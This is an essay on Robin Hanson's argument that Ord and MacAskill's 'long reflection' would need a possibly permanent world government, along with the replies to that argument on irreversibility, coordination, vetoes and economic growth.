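# Robin Hanson's critique of the long reflection

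## The long reflection and Hanson's objection

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting from centuries to a million years, in which a humanity already safe from extinction would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill put forward the idea between 2018 and 2020. Both had helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Both are also longtermists, meaning they think that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time", as MacAskill put it in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

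The economist Robin Hanson objected in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) that nobody could hold off irreversible change for so long without a world government, and that such a government might never end. A world government here means a single authority able to impose its decisions everywhere, which is more than a set of treaties that bind states on a few matters. MacAskill has since treated the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his term in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) for any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future.

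### The proposal

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, makes the long reflection part of what he calls a grand strategy for humanity. His subject is existential risk, meaning any risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, or a dystopia with no way out. The strategy has three phases:

1. Existential security: humanity reaches a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low".
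2. The long reflection: humanity takes its time to decide which of the possible futures would be best.
3. Achieving our potential: humanity acts on the answer.

Ord works through the arithmetic of staying safe. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. Suppose instead that the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would then be

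(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

*What is existential security*, a commentary posted on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), adds that the risk need not keep falling if it is small enough. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years. Either way, somebody has to keep the safeguards working for a very long time, and Ord expects "major changes to our norms and institutions" before the reflection begins.

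Ord puts safety first because humanity usually manages risk by trial and error, and nobody could adjust after an existential catastrophe. Such risks have to be foreseen rather than learned from experience. The long reflection applies the same reasoning to choices about what civilisation is for, since some of those may also be impossible to revise. When Wiblin, Koehler and Harris interviewed him for *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), Ord compared the sequence to putting out the fires in a house and fitting alarms and sprinklers before deciding how to use what one has.

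Ord wants the long reflection to reach a final answer about which future is best. This would be the true answer if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise the one people would converge on under ideal reflection. If reason cannot settle every dispute, he would look for the best conciliation between the remaining views, and in an endnote he discusses rival worldviews making a deal to divide up the galaxies. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes these passages and asks who "we" refers to in them. It concludes that "we" must mean something close to the whole species, so the reflection would be partly a political process.

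MacAskill came to the idea by thinking about moral error. In an interview excerpted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he points to Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. People today probably hold beliefs that their descendants will find just as abominable, so it would be reckless to spread present values through space before checking them.

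Ord guesses in the book that the checking would take "centuries (or more)", and he told Wiblin and colleagues that it could last as long as it needed to. The other estimates collected in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* are higher. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and Wei Dai, writing on the forum LessWrong in 2019, suggested thousands or millions of years. MacAskill spoke of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and then of "perhaps" a million years in the Future of Life Institute's September 2018 podcast *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. He defended these figures by comparing them with the time available. By his reckoning, the Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, of which a million years is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and the stars will burn for far longer.

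MacAskill's version of the period is also the more static of the two. For tens of thousands of years, people would research what matters and keep as many options open as they could, without settling the stars or building civilisation in any one particular way. He called it reckless to skip this process by telling advanced AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

Neither MacAskill nor Ord predicted that a long reflection would happen, and MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that it was very unlikely. Ord writes from what he calls the perspective of humanity, asking what all humans, past, present and future, would do if they could act as a single agent. When Koehler suggested that a real long reflection might look like ordinary politics, Ord granted that getting anywhere near the ideal would be a serious challenge and that people would fight over it. Hanson's objection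 starts from this gap between the ideal and how people actually behave. He asks what anyone would have to build to make billions of separate people act like Ord's single agent.

### What Ord says about government

Ord had already considered enforcement. He writes that many existential risks may require most or all of the world's nations to coordinate quickly, and he sees benefits in centralising some of the work. His options range from small improvements at minor agencies to major changes to bodies such as the UN Security Council, or entirely new institutions. Some early writers on existential risk went further and called for a form of world government.

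Ord is wary of that phrase when it means a politically homogeneous world with a single point of control. He warns that such a world could raise existential risk overall, either through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that it would be better to have only the "bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future.

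Totalitarianism is rule that seeks to control all of social life and permits no rival centre of power. The economist Bryan Caplan worried that a more unified world government would make lasting global totalitarianism more likely, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on his work. Ord calls this type of outcome an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia". He described one to Wiblin and colleagues in which a few people live well, oppress everyone else, and use surveillance, lie detection or genetic engineering to make their rule permanent. Ord considers the moment of lock-in to be the catastrophe. If humanity instead drifts down a bad path for millions of years but could have turned back at any point, he calls that a failure to achieve our potential.

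MacAskill shares the concern. He uses "value lock-in" to mean an event after which a single value system, or set of value systems, persists for an extremely long time. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a Reason article on his later book, lists the founding of a world government as one example.

Hanson therefore had to show only that the two philosophers' proposal requires a world state, since neither needed persuading that one would be dangerous. Ord's "bare minimum" is the amount of binding law it takes to prevent threats to existential security, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord does not say what it would take to hold off irreversible choices during the reflection that follows.

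### Stocker's critique

Critics had objected to the idea within months of the publication of Ord's book. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction*, a May 2020 opinion piece, complained that safety agencies keep finding more things to forbid, and that moral philosophers, who by Ord's own account disagree about almost everything, lack the expertise to guide the world. Both complaints concern who would be in charge and don't address what a long reflection would have to prevent.

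In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a blog post of 14 August 2020, Felix Stocker asked whether humanity could reach and sustain a long reflection, and whether it would find the best future even then. He doubted that anyone could eliminate existential risk without making the kind of momentous, irreversible decisions that the reflection is supposed to precede. He thought that getting there would need radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power.

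Stocker thought incentives would make the long reflection hard to sustain. Many individuals and groups would have to give up short-term gains, so authoritarian institutions would have to stop them from acting in their own rational self-interest. He also did not expect anyone to solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum", and he was unsure that a single best future existed to be found. He asked why humanity would ever want to stop if it did manage to philosophise together for 10,000 years.

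Hanson quoted much of this with approval. His own argument also includes a powerful global authority and a reflection that never ends, but he gives new reasons for both. Stocker's authority has to remove dangers and restrain the self-interested, while Hanson's has to restrain ordinary social change. Stocker asked about stopping to challenge the point of the reflection, whereas Hanson worried that people who wanted to stop would find no way to do it. The EA Forum entry cites both men for the objection that eliminating existential risk already requires irreversible decisions, but in Hanson's post that objection appears only in Stocker's words.

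### Hanson's argument

Hanson published the post no later than 3 October 2021, when Stefan Schubert shared a link to it on the EA Forum. The 20 October date in some bibliographies therefore cannot be right.

Most of the post is quotation. Hanson's own case fills three paragraphs, and it comes apart into five premises and a conclusion:

1. People's small local choices are often correlated, from person to person and from year to year. Within a few decades they add up to changes so broad and deep that undoing them would be enormously expensive, even where it is possible in principle. Practically irreversible change of this kind is common.
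2. A long reflection would have to prevent such change for centuries or longer.
3. Prevention on that scale takes global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than anyone needs in order to head off a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroids or pandemics. It would deserve the name "world government".
4. A regime that allowed only the changes needed for philosophical discussion would transform society, including what people think about change itself. They would get used to a static world, and many would come to see it as proper or even ideal.
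5. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group might be able to veto any proposal to end it.
6. Therefore there is a "very real possibility" that the regime would continue for ever.

Hanson gives no example of practically irreversible change, but the car would serve as one. Millions of people bought cars, builders put houses where drivers could reach them, and councils laid roads. Hardly any of those decisions was final, but together they produced cities that nobody could now rebuild around walking without ruinous expense. No one ever made a single decision to build cities this way that a cautious world could have postponed.

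Hanson argues least for the second premise, which depends on reading Ord's caution about irreversible action as a ban on all practically irreversible change. Ord's wording is narrower. He asks humanity to be "sufficiently confident" in its broad aim before each bold step that could plausibly lock in much of the future, and his examples include genetically improving human biology. Drifting customs and growing suburbs are not obviously on that list, and defenders of the idea have replied to Hanson along these lines. But another of Ord's examples is giving people the freedom to adopt a great variety of new biological forms. Individuals all over the world would use that freedom one at a time, so an authority that withheld it would have to watch them all. MacAskill's version, 10,000 years without any attempt to build civilisation in a particular way, fits Hanson's description even better.

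Hanson argues that a veto would follow if the rules demanded a strong consensus, but Ord's book sets no such rule and even allows for a compromise between views that never converge. Still, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he hoped for "a consensus that stands the test of time", so Hanson did not invent the requirement. If the regime lasts because a veto traps people who want to leave, it is a lock-in by Ord's definition, and so an existential catastrophe. If it lasts because people have grown fond of their static world, and they could leave whenever they liked, it looks more like what Ord calls failure to achieve our potential. Hanson's argument does not distinguish between the two, and the replies to it disagree about how likely either one is.

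Hanson's post is milder on one point than its title suggests. He objects that a world government would be intrusive and might be permanent, but he does not predict terror or a dictator. The word "totalitarianism" appears only in the passage he quotes from Ord. He made his argument that central control stifles competition in a 2022 review of MacAskill, not in this post.

Hanson closes by wondering how so many people came to favour the long reflection, and guesses that they "don't talk enough to social scientists". His argument doesn't depend on this guess.

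Hanson concedes that people could perhaps hold back change briefly in a handful of fields, so that they had longer to think about the most important decisions. But he finds the wholesale prevention of practically irreversible change over many centuries inconsistent with "anything like our familiar world." Ord's short list of bold steps could count as a handful of fields, but his timescale of centuries is harder to describe as brief.

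## Would preventing irreversible change require a world government?

Hanson argues that preventing practically irreversible change would require a world government because it would mean controlling so many choices. Such a ban would bind nearly everyone, while a ban on nuclear war binds a few governments.

### How small choices add up

Correlation between people's choices matters to Hanson's argument, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a million people each take one step to the left or right at random. Most of the steps cancel out, typically leaving a total of about 1,000 steps in one direction. If everyone steps the same way, the total is a million. Even a correlation of only 0.01 between any two people's steps raises the typical total to about 100,000. Hanson adds that expectations and desires are correlated too. Many car owners came to want the life that cars made possible, so undoing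 the change would mean altering what people want as well as what they have built.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a much older case, the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have voted against the change if they could have. Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

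An authority that wanted to hold off the shift to farming would have had to forbid planting, or at least planting on a scale that let one settlement outgrow its neighbours. It would have needed inspectors in every fertile valley, because a single band that broke the rule could grow until the others had to copy it or leave. It would also have had to act early, when the only sign of change was a few people sowing seed near a camp, because by the time the consequences were plain there were too many people to feed by foraging.

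Unlike the car, farming does not support Hanson's "few decades", because it took thousands of years to spread. It also spread partly by conquest. But MacAskill's reflection would last 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began. Over that period, a regime would have to recognize the next change as large as farming while it still seemed minor.

Governments have found it easier to control particular dangers. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors know what a plant that makes them looks like. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no army. As Assadi describes it, the agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it finds to be seeking weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments also limited the use of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without giving anyone authority over the rest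 of economic life. Such arrangements sometimes fail, as North Korea's nuclear weapons show, but each starts from a short list of things to look for. Nobody could write that list for correlated change in general. Hanson is right that preventing all such change would take far more than Ord's bare minimum of binding constraints, but it is less clear that a long reflection has to prevent all of it.

### Irreversible in principle

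One commenter on the EA Forum replied to Hanson's post that a long reflection could permit many changes that are extremely hard to undo, as long as they are reversible in principle. It would need to keep "a core of truth-seeking" guiding its long-term direction and strictly rule out changes that nobody could ever reverse. On this view, people could go on building cities around the car, since a determined civilisation could rebuild them given centuries.

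Hanson answered in the same thread that reversibility depends on how much cost and coordination a reversal would take. If one allows enough of both, he wrote, it isn't clear that choices are ever irreversible, "besides total extinction". This is awkward for the defence, because if the reflection forbids only extinction, it adds hardly anything to the existential security that was supposed to come before it.

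*Reversibility*, another EA Forum post, uses a stricter definition, in which reversing an action means undoing all its consequences, and an action is reversible if this takes a finite time. Under a literal reading, a ban on irreversible change would forbid almost everything, because no later policy can undo the deaths that occur while a policy is in force, or the births of people who would not otherwise have existed. A usable rule would have to specify which consequences count and how hard reversal can be before a change is treated as irreversible. But working out which consequences count is part of the purpose of the long reflection.

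People could still agree on a provisional rule, such as treating a step as irreversible if people who later regretted it could no longer reach what it had started. Space settlement and the release of self-copying agents are good tests of such a rule because they suggest different versions of it.

Settlers with a long head start at close to the speed of light cannot be called back. As Assadi notes, the expansion of the universe will also cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. After that, no amount of money or coordination could bring the settlers' descendants back. He also suggests that competition among these descendants might cause those who use their resources for anything except making more of themselves to gradually lose ground to those who do nothing else. So changes other than extinction may also be irreversible in principle.

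Self-copying agents are a harder case. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves and compete for work. Those that focus better or fear failure more would multiply, and traits that did not help them would disappear, much as whales lost their feet. In an extreme version, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the minds lose consciousness because it does not help them compete. In principle, people could reverse all this by switching off every computer. The hard line proposed on the forum would therefore allow the agents' release, although it might change the future more than any city plan. The provisional rule would forbid it, since the copies would soon be running on machines whose owners would not want to give them up.

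The two cases also differ in how hard a ban would be to enforce. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that nobody could fund research into Alzheimer's disease and ageing while forbidding, for thousands of years, every treatment that extended life beyond 120. Too many people would want the treatment for themselves. Interstellar ships are easier to delay because they are currently expensive to develop and offer little benefit to any individual. A treaty among the few states that could build one might be enough. Copying software is cheap and can be profitable. Enforcing a ban on it would require access to computers everywhere, which is close to the intrusive authority that Hanson predicted.

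### Waiting only before cosmic decisions

*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, rejects as untenable the idea of freezing progress for 1,000 years while people sit in armchairs, and adds that Ord never meant the long reflection as a very exact proposal. It keeps only a duty to think carefully before "extremely big decisions of cosmic significance", above all before anyone spreads to other star systems and transforms them. The essay calls this core idea "very modest and even a bit trivial". With AI doing much of the thinking, the wait might last only a few years.

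Like MacAskill, the essay warns against spreading present moral errors, such as factory farming, through space. Its case for waiting also rests on how far moral theories diverge when populations are very large. Under totalism, a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare before adding. If the threshold is 2 and a billion people each have a welfare of 1, their total value is plus one billion under totalism and minus one billion under the critical-level view. A civilisation that acted on the wrong theory could fill galaxies with lives that make things worse.

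This version requires little more than the limited delays Hanson had already conceded might be possible. Customs, cities and family sizes could keep changing. But the essay also says that "we" should not let private actors transform the universe by accident, without specifying who would stop them. A single launch would end the delay, so the rule would have to bind everyone capable of one. As long as only a handful of states are, enforcement would resemble nuclear inspection more than the regime Hanson describes.

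Some people would also drop the wait. The political economy researcher Andrew Kao suggests holding the long reflection on the way to the stars, since travellers will have thousands or even billions of years in transit. A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* also favours reflecting while expanding, arguing that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. Neither plan needs an enforcer, but travellers who stop to think cannot hold back those who don't. If Assadi is right about competition in space, those who don't stop will end up with most of it.

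### Economic growth

*Liberalism Forever*, a paper published in August 2026 by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, comes close to Hanson's conclusion by a different argument. Goldstein teaches at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib teaches law at the University of Houston. They argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for governing even the far future. A Forethought podcast episode about the paper, also titled *Liberalism Forever*, presents this as their "null hypothesis", which anyone proposing new institutions has to overturn. They call the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but could turn illiberal in practice.

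Their argument is that liberal institutions produce economic growth, and growth produces radical change. At 3 per cent a year an economy doubles about every 23 years, and after 200 years it is

1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ 369

times its original size. (The paper says roughly 360.) A society cannot spend those 200 years preparing for such a change while the change is going on around it. If the reflection has to come first, it must block the growth.

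The result depends heavily on the growth rate and the period. At 1 per cent a year, the economy would be about seven times larger after 200 years. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about 10¹²⁸ times larger after 10,000 years, while the observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms. It seems very unlikely that any economy could grow that much, with or without a ban. The argument is therefore strongest against a reflection lasting a few centuries, as Ord estimates, and applies less to most of MacAskill's 10,000 years.

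Goldstein and Salib consider three versions of a long reflection. The most restrictive blocks growth, and they ask whether that would mean banning space settlement and AI development. They would rather hand out property rights in space and let people trade. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse had worried that whoever reached the resources of space first would keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. If they are right, early settlement would be less permanent than it looks. But American courts were able to break up Standard Oil, and no court may be able to enforce a ruling on a settlement many light years away. Their stronger point is that more of the cosmos becomes unreachable with every year of delay. A strict ban on anything irreversible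 in principle would therefore rule out waiting too.

Alternatively, the long reflection may be something that liberal societies have been doing for centuries, as voters and consumers keep revising their views of what is valuable. Goldstein and Salib do not object to that, but they cannot see what new process proponents of the long reflection would then be proposing. Ord's proposal differs in the order of events, because he wants reflection to come before any bold step. Liberal societies revise their values while they act, and neither elections nor markets ensure that the revision comes first.

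The remaining possibility is to hand the reflection to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what happens if its verdict differs vastly from what people believe. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal. If the AI may only argue its case in public, they doubt that it would have much effect, because it might fail to convince people of its peculiar ideals. That doubt seems too quick, since many moral reformers began with ideals that their neighbours found peculiar. The objection to force is harder to answer. An essay in Forethought's newsletter defends handing decisions to philosophically reflective AIs. It answers the charge that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. That comparison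 does not show that people would consent to either loss of power. Goldstein and Salib would prefer to give the vote to AIs that have values of their own.

Growth by itself does not seem to rule out a choice of values. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold in the past two centuries, and in the same period most countries abolished slavery and gave women the vote. The figure of 369 measures how much an economy produces, not what it produces. But particular kinds of growth are dangerous. If AIs could vote and anyone could copy them, whoever bought the most computing power could buy elections. Goldstein and Salib, who defend liberalism, themselves consider capping the AIs' share of the vote or limiting their reproduction by law. They would put many such rules in constitutions, where an ordinary majority could not repeal them, so even they would settle a few things in advance.

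Economic growth makes narrow bans harder to enforce. In an economy 369 times larger, a rich individual might be able to afford a ship that only a great power could afford today. A treaty among a few launching states would then have to become a rule for many people, and enforcing it would take many more inspectors. The authority would have to grow with the economy or slow the economy's growth.

### Alternatives to a world government

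Assadi is concerned with what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent it:

- World government: a single authority bans practices that bring military or economic advantage but have bad long-run effects.
- Strong multilateral coordination: states or other actors agree among themselves to forgo such practices.
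- Strong defensive advantage: communities can ignore their competitors, because nobody is able to overrun them.

If nothing else could restrain competition, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi does not estimate how likely these conditions are. If each had a 30 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance that none would hold would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Confidence that humanity will choose its future requires confidence that at least one of the conditions will hold.

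People can coordinate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, and each boat moved to the next spot every day. The fishers enforced the scheme themselves, and could presumably see when somebody was in the wrong place.

States find it harder to check on each other. The United States, for instance, could not easily prove its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack without weakening that ability. States also struggle to commit themselves to agreements. A country that settles for 60 per cent of a disputed resource may use the strength it gains to demand the rest. The remedies Assadi considers include reliable lie detectors, large deposits that a treaty-breaker would forfeit, and robots that rivals build together to enforce their agreements. A 2015 programming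 contest shows how the robots could go wrong. Contestants had to write innocent-looking code for a nuclear disarmament inspection, and the winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon.

Assadi adds that coordination would be easier if people's values converged, through better evidence or moral insight. Defenders of the long reflection cannot rely on this for the coordination they need at the start, because they hope values will have converged by the end.

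Very strong coordination is also hard to distinguish from government. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, its loose first constitution, and he says that global bodies able to enforce their decisions directly would have become a world government. Hanson's term "world government" would fit a coalition that inspected every computer and punished every violator, whatever its members called it, but not one that policed only interstellar launches.

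A strong defensive advantage would require the least force. Before long-distance navigation, farmers could not reach the most isolated hunter-gatherers, such as the Andaman islanders, who kept their way of life without needing anyone's permission. The distances of space might protect communities in the same way, though Assadi thinks it unclear whether future technology will favour defence. But safety from conquest would not protect a community from the correlated choices of its own members, which are Hanson's subject, or stop its neighbours from making irreversible changes to their own share of the universe. Communities would each reflect separately, instead of making the species-wide decision that Ord describes.

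Creating a world government would be hard to undo. The EA Forum entry lists global governance among the irreversible decisions humanity would have to make to become safe, and suggests that it may therefore make no sense to divide the future into a stage of safety and a stage of reflection. If Hanson is right that the long reflection requires a world government, humanity would have to make one of the decisions it most wanted to postpone before it could postpone the others.

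## Could such a regime ever be ended?

Hanson gives two reasons why the regime might last forever. People who grow up in a static world may come to prefer it, and those who want to leave may be unable to get everyone else to agree.

### Growing used to a static world

A long reflection lasting ten thousand years would span about 400 generations. Its founders would remember why they had halted change and what they meant to do afterwards. Their distant descendants would know of other ways of life only from old records, and would have built their schools and careers around debating values. Hanson cites no evidence that they would come to approve of this way of life, but people do tend to approve of the customs they grow up with. MacAskill relies on the same tendency when he worries about present moral errors.

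Suppose that after 5,000 years most people conclude that a quiet, contemplative world is the best possible. They may have discovered a truth about value, or they may just be used to their lives. They would find it hard to tell which, because they would have no other kind of society to compare with their own.

Larks, an EA Forum contributor, argued in 2022 that halting material progress would also damage the reasoning the halt was meant to allow. Larks was criticizing a harsh version of the long reflection, with no space settlement and little or no economic growth, and granted that proponents of the long reflection might not intend this version.

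The argument is that practical failure limits self-deception. A tribe that deceives itself too badly can no longer hunt, and a firm that misreads its customers loses money. Without such tests, ideas would still compete, but more of them would win by being fun to believe or by stigmatising doubters. Without growth, people could gain mainly at each other's expense, so they would put their effort into politics and use moral arguments as weapons. Larks mentions Japan's centuries of seclusion, which produced no great advance that Larks knew of, and claims that ideas developed without regard for truth take hold more easily in universities than in business.

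An obvious objection is that hunting and trade test beliefs about how the world works but do little to test beliefs about what is good. Larks answers that some moral truths may depend on facts, such as what happens when people are free to choose, and that engineers and traders develop habits of careful thought that philosophers can borrow. The point about habits is plausible, but competition is a poor test of morals, since for centuries it rewarded the merchants and planters who ran the Atlantic slave trade.

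In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wants a long reflection to include diverse cultures and fairly free migration, so that people can show which societies they prefer by moving. This would make the world less static than Hanson assumes and give people different societies to compare. Larks doubts that it would work well, because a society with hardly any children might attract migrants while depending on a less pleasant neighbour to raise the next generation. MacAskill also suggests preventing any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest, which might force a popular country to close its borders.

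A reader who replied to Larks pointed out that people form different values when every urgent problem is under control, and are less likely to build their lives around a cause. If so, a long reflection might produce few of the committed campaigners that a movement to end it would need.

### Who could block the end

The consensus rule is Hanson's interpretation. Ord's test is sufficient confidence before each bold step, which would not require a vote to end the reflection. People might approve genetic improvements in one century and the settlement of nearby stars in another. But someone has to judge whether confidence is sufficient, and anyone whose agreement is necessary can veto that step.

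Hanson gives no numbers, so the following illustration uses invented ones. Twenty blocs vote once a decade on whether to end the regime, and each independently favours ending it with probability 0.8. If the vote has to be unanimous, the chance of success is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 per cent a decade, and the average wait is some 870 years. The table gives the average wait under other rules and levels of support.

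| Blocs that must agree | Support of 0.8 | Support of 0.7 | Support of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 10 years | 11 years | 24 years |
| 15 of 20 | 12 years | 24 years | 480 years |
| 18 of 20 | 49 years | 280 years | 50,000 years |
| All 20 | 870 years | 12,500 years | 10.5 million years |

With support at 0.8, a simple majority rule would almost certainly end the regime at the first vote. If unanimity is required, a fall in support from 0.8 to 0.7 makes the wait about 14 times longer. Hanson's two reasons therefore reinforce each other, because even mild habituation can greatly prolong the regime when every bloc has a veto.

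The assumption that blocs decide independently matters a great deal. If they all changed their minds together, as Hanson's remarks on correlated expectations might suggest, even a vote requiring unanimity would succeed 80 per cent of the time. But a single bloc that had made permanent reflection part of its religion would vote no every decade, and the wait would be endless whatever the other nineteen wanted.

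People sometimes get around a veto. Any change to the Articles of Confederation needed the consent of all thirteen American states, and Rhode Island had used its veto to block a federal import duty. The framers of the 1787 Constitution provided that it would take effect once nine states had ratified it. They could do this because the central government was too weak to stop them. A regime able to prevent irreversible change worldwide would be much harder to bypass.

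### Making the regime lapse

The founders could reverse the veto by having the regime lapse every ten years unless the blocs voted to renew it. Under a unanimity rule, any one bloc could then end it. But the regime might end too soon. If each bloc independently favoured renewal with probability 0.95, all twenty would agree only 36 per cent of the time, and the regime would last about 16 years on average. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, each bloc would have to be about 99.997 per cent likely to vote yes every time.

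Renewal by simple majority is more practical. If support for continuing stayed at 0.85, the regime would have roughly a 78 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 consecutive votes. If support fell to 0.5, it would probably lapse at the next vote. This rule removes the small group's veto, the most alarming part of Hanson's argument.

An expiry date would not solve the problem of habituation, since people who had come to love the static world would keep renewing the regime. Rulers could also control who votes. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then Hitler had banned every other party, and the Reichstag renewed the act.

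Fear could also keep the regime in place, even without a dictator. If one authority both prevented engineered plagues and held back irreversible change, voting to let it lapse would mean giving up protection from plagues. Few people would risk that, however tired they were of reflecting. The founders would do better to make the safety rules permanent and let only the limits on irreversible change expire. That requires keeping the two sets of rules separate, which is easier if the limits cover a few large projects than if they cover social change in general.

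### Regimes without rivals

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) examines what ended the dictatorships of the last century, most of which did not end through formal rules. In *What the Future Holds*, a 2005 summary of the argument, he notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years before its defeat in war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

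He thinks a regime's survival depends on new leaders who still believe in it. But a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from abroad, or it will fall dangerously behind. What they learn there demoralises them, which makes it hard to preserve their belief in the regime.

A world state would not face this choice, because it would have no rival to keep up with and no foreign army to fear. Its future leaders would also have no freer country to visit. Assadi counts a world government among the few things that could stop harmful competition between states, but it would also stop the competition that brings down bad governments. Caplan therefore considers "movement in the direction of world government" the great political danger.

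In a passage he repeated on the website Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed at a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. The risk must be higher if some world government is certain to form. For example, if the chance of one forming were 25 per cent, Caplan's figure would imply a 20 per cent chance that a world government, once formed, would become totalitarian and last.

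Caplan's examples are states that ruled by terror, and Hanson does not predict that a long reflection would do so. But rivals also unsettle milder regimes. Japan's rulers, for example, began to give up their policy of isolation after American warships arrived in 1853. A world devoted to reflection would have no such rivals unless it had let some people opt out.

Caplan's other great danger is any technology that solves the problem of succession. Advanced AI might solve it, since a system that faithfully carried out its founders' instructions would not need heirs. A Crooked Timber blog post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes a paper that MacAskill cites. According to the paper, an institution could pursue its agenda "for at least millions of years" if most of the world's economic and military powers founded it and gave it the means to defend itself. The post's author calls it utopian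 to expect the great powers to choose world peace. That is a good reason to doubt that such an institution will ever exist, but it cannot reassure defenders of a long reflection, who need the great powers to agree on something at least as ambitious.

### Would a world government hold together?

Hanson has since written, in *Beware Competent World Govt* (about 2026), that a world government using an existing form of government "probably wouldn't last long". He argues that existing forms seem less competent and less accountable at larger scales, and that a world government would meet strong resistance from people who thought it illegitimate.

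This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's 2021 warning that the regime might last forever, although a "very real possibility" need not be likely. The two claims are compatible if the regime would be more vulnerable early on than later. At first, people would remember independence and resent the new authority, and incompetent officials would add to that resentment. If the regime survived for several generations, people would get used to it and resist less. The chance of permanence is then the chance that the regime survives the early period multiplied by the chance that it lasts after that, and Hanson's later remark lowers only the first.

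Hanson expects futarchy to make larger governments workable by reducing the inefficiencies that now limit the size of organisations. Under this system, people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose policies. If the goal is a longer average life, for example, traders bet on how long people will live if the government adopts a proposed policy and how long if it does not. The government adopts the policy if the first estimate is higher, and bets on the option it rejects are called off. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that past societies left so much to competition partly because their governments were not competent enough to replace it.

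A world futarchy given the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals from arising. Hanson fears that humanity would then shrink comfortably towards extinction. He thinks a large futarchy with a different goal might help people reach the stars.

Even so, futarchy looks badly suited to running a long reflection. Hanson writes in *Futarchy Futurism* that futarchy is better at stopping a few large mistakes than at preventing a slow decline caused by many small decisions, and his case against the long reflection rests on such small decisions. The markets would also need a measurable goal, and nobody could settle a bet on whether humanity had found the correct moral theory. Futarchy might keep a world government in power without helping it hold back change or recognise when the reflection was complete.

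### A shorter reflection

Neither Ord nor MacAskill seems to have published a direct reply to Hanson. In the EA Forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a commenter attributed the dispute to "a fundamental values difference", citing *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a society of computer emulations of particular human brains. That society would contain little of what people now value, and the commenter did not think Hanson found it undesirable. This difference in values may explain why the benefits of a long reflection do not tempt him, but it does not answer the argument about permanence. Someone who wants the future to be good by present human standards has at least as much reason as Hanson to fear a regime that nobody can end.

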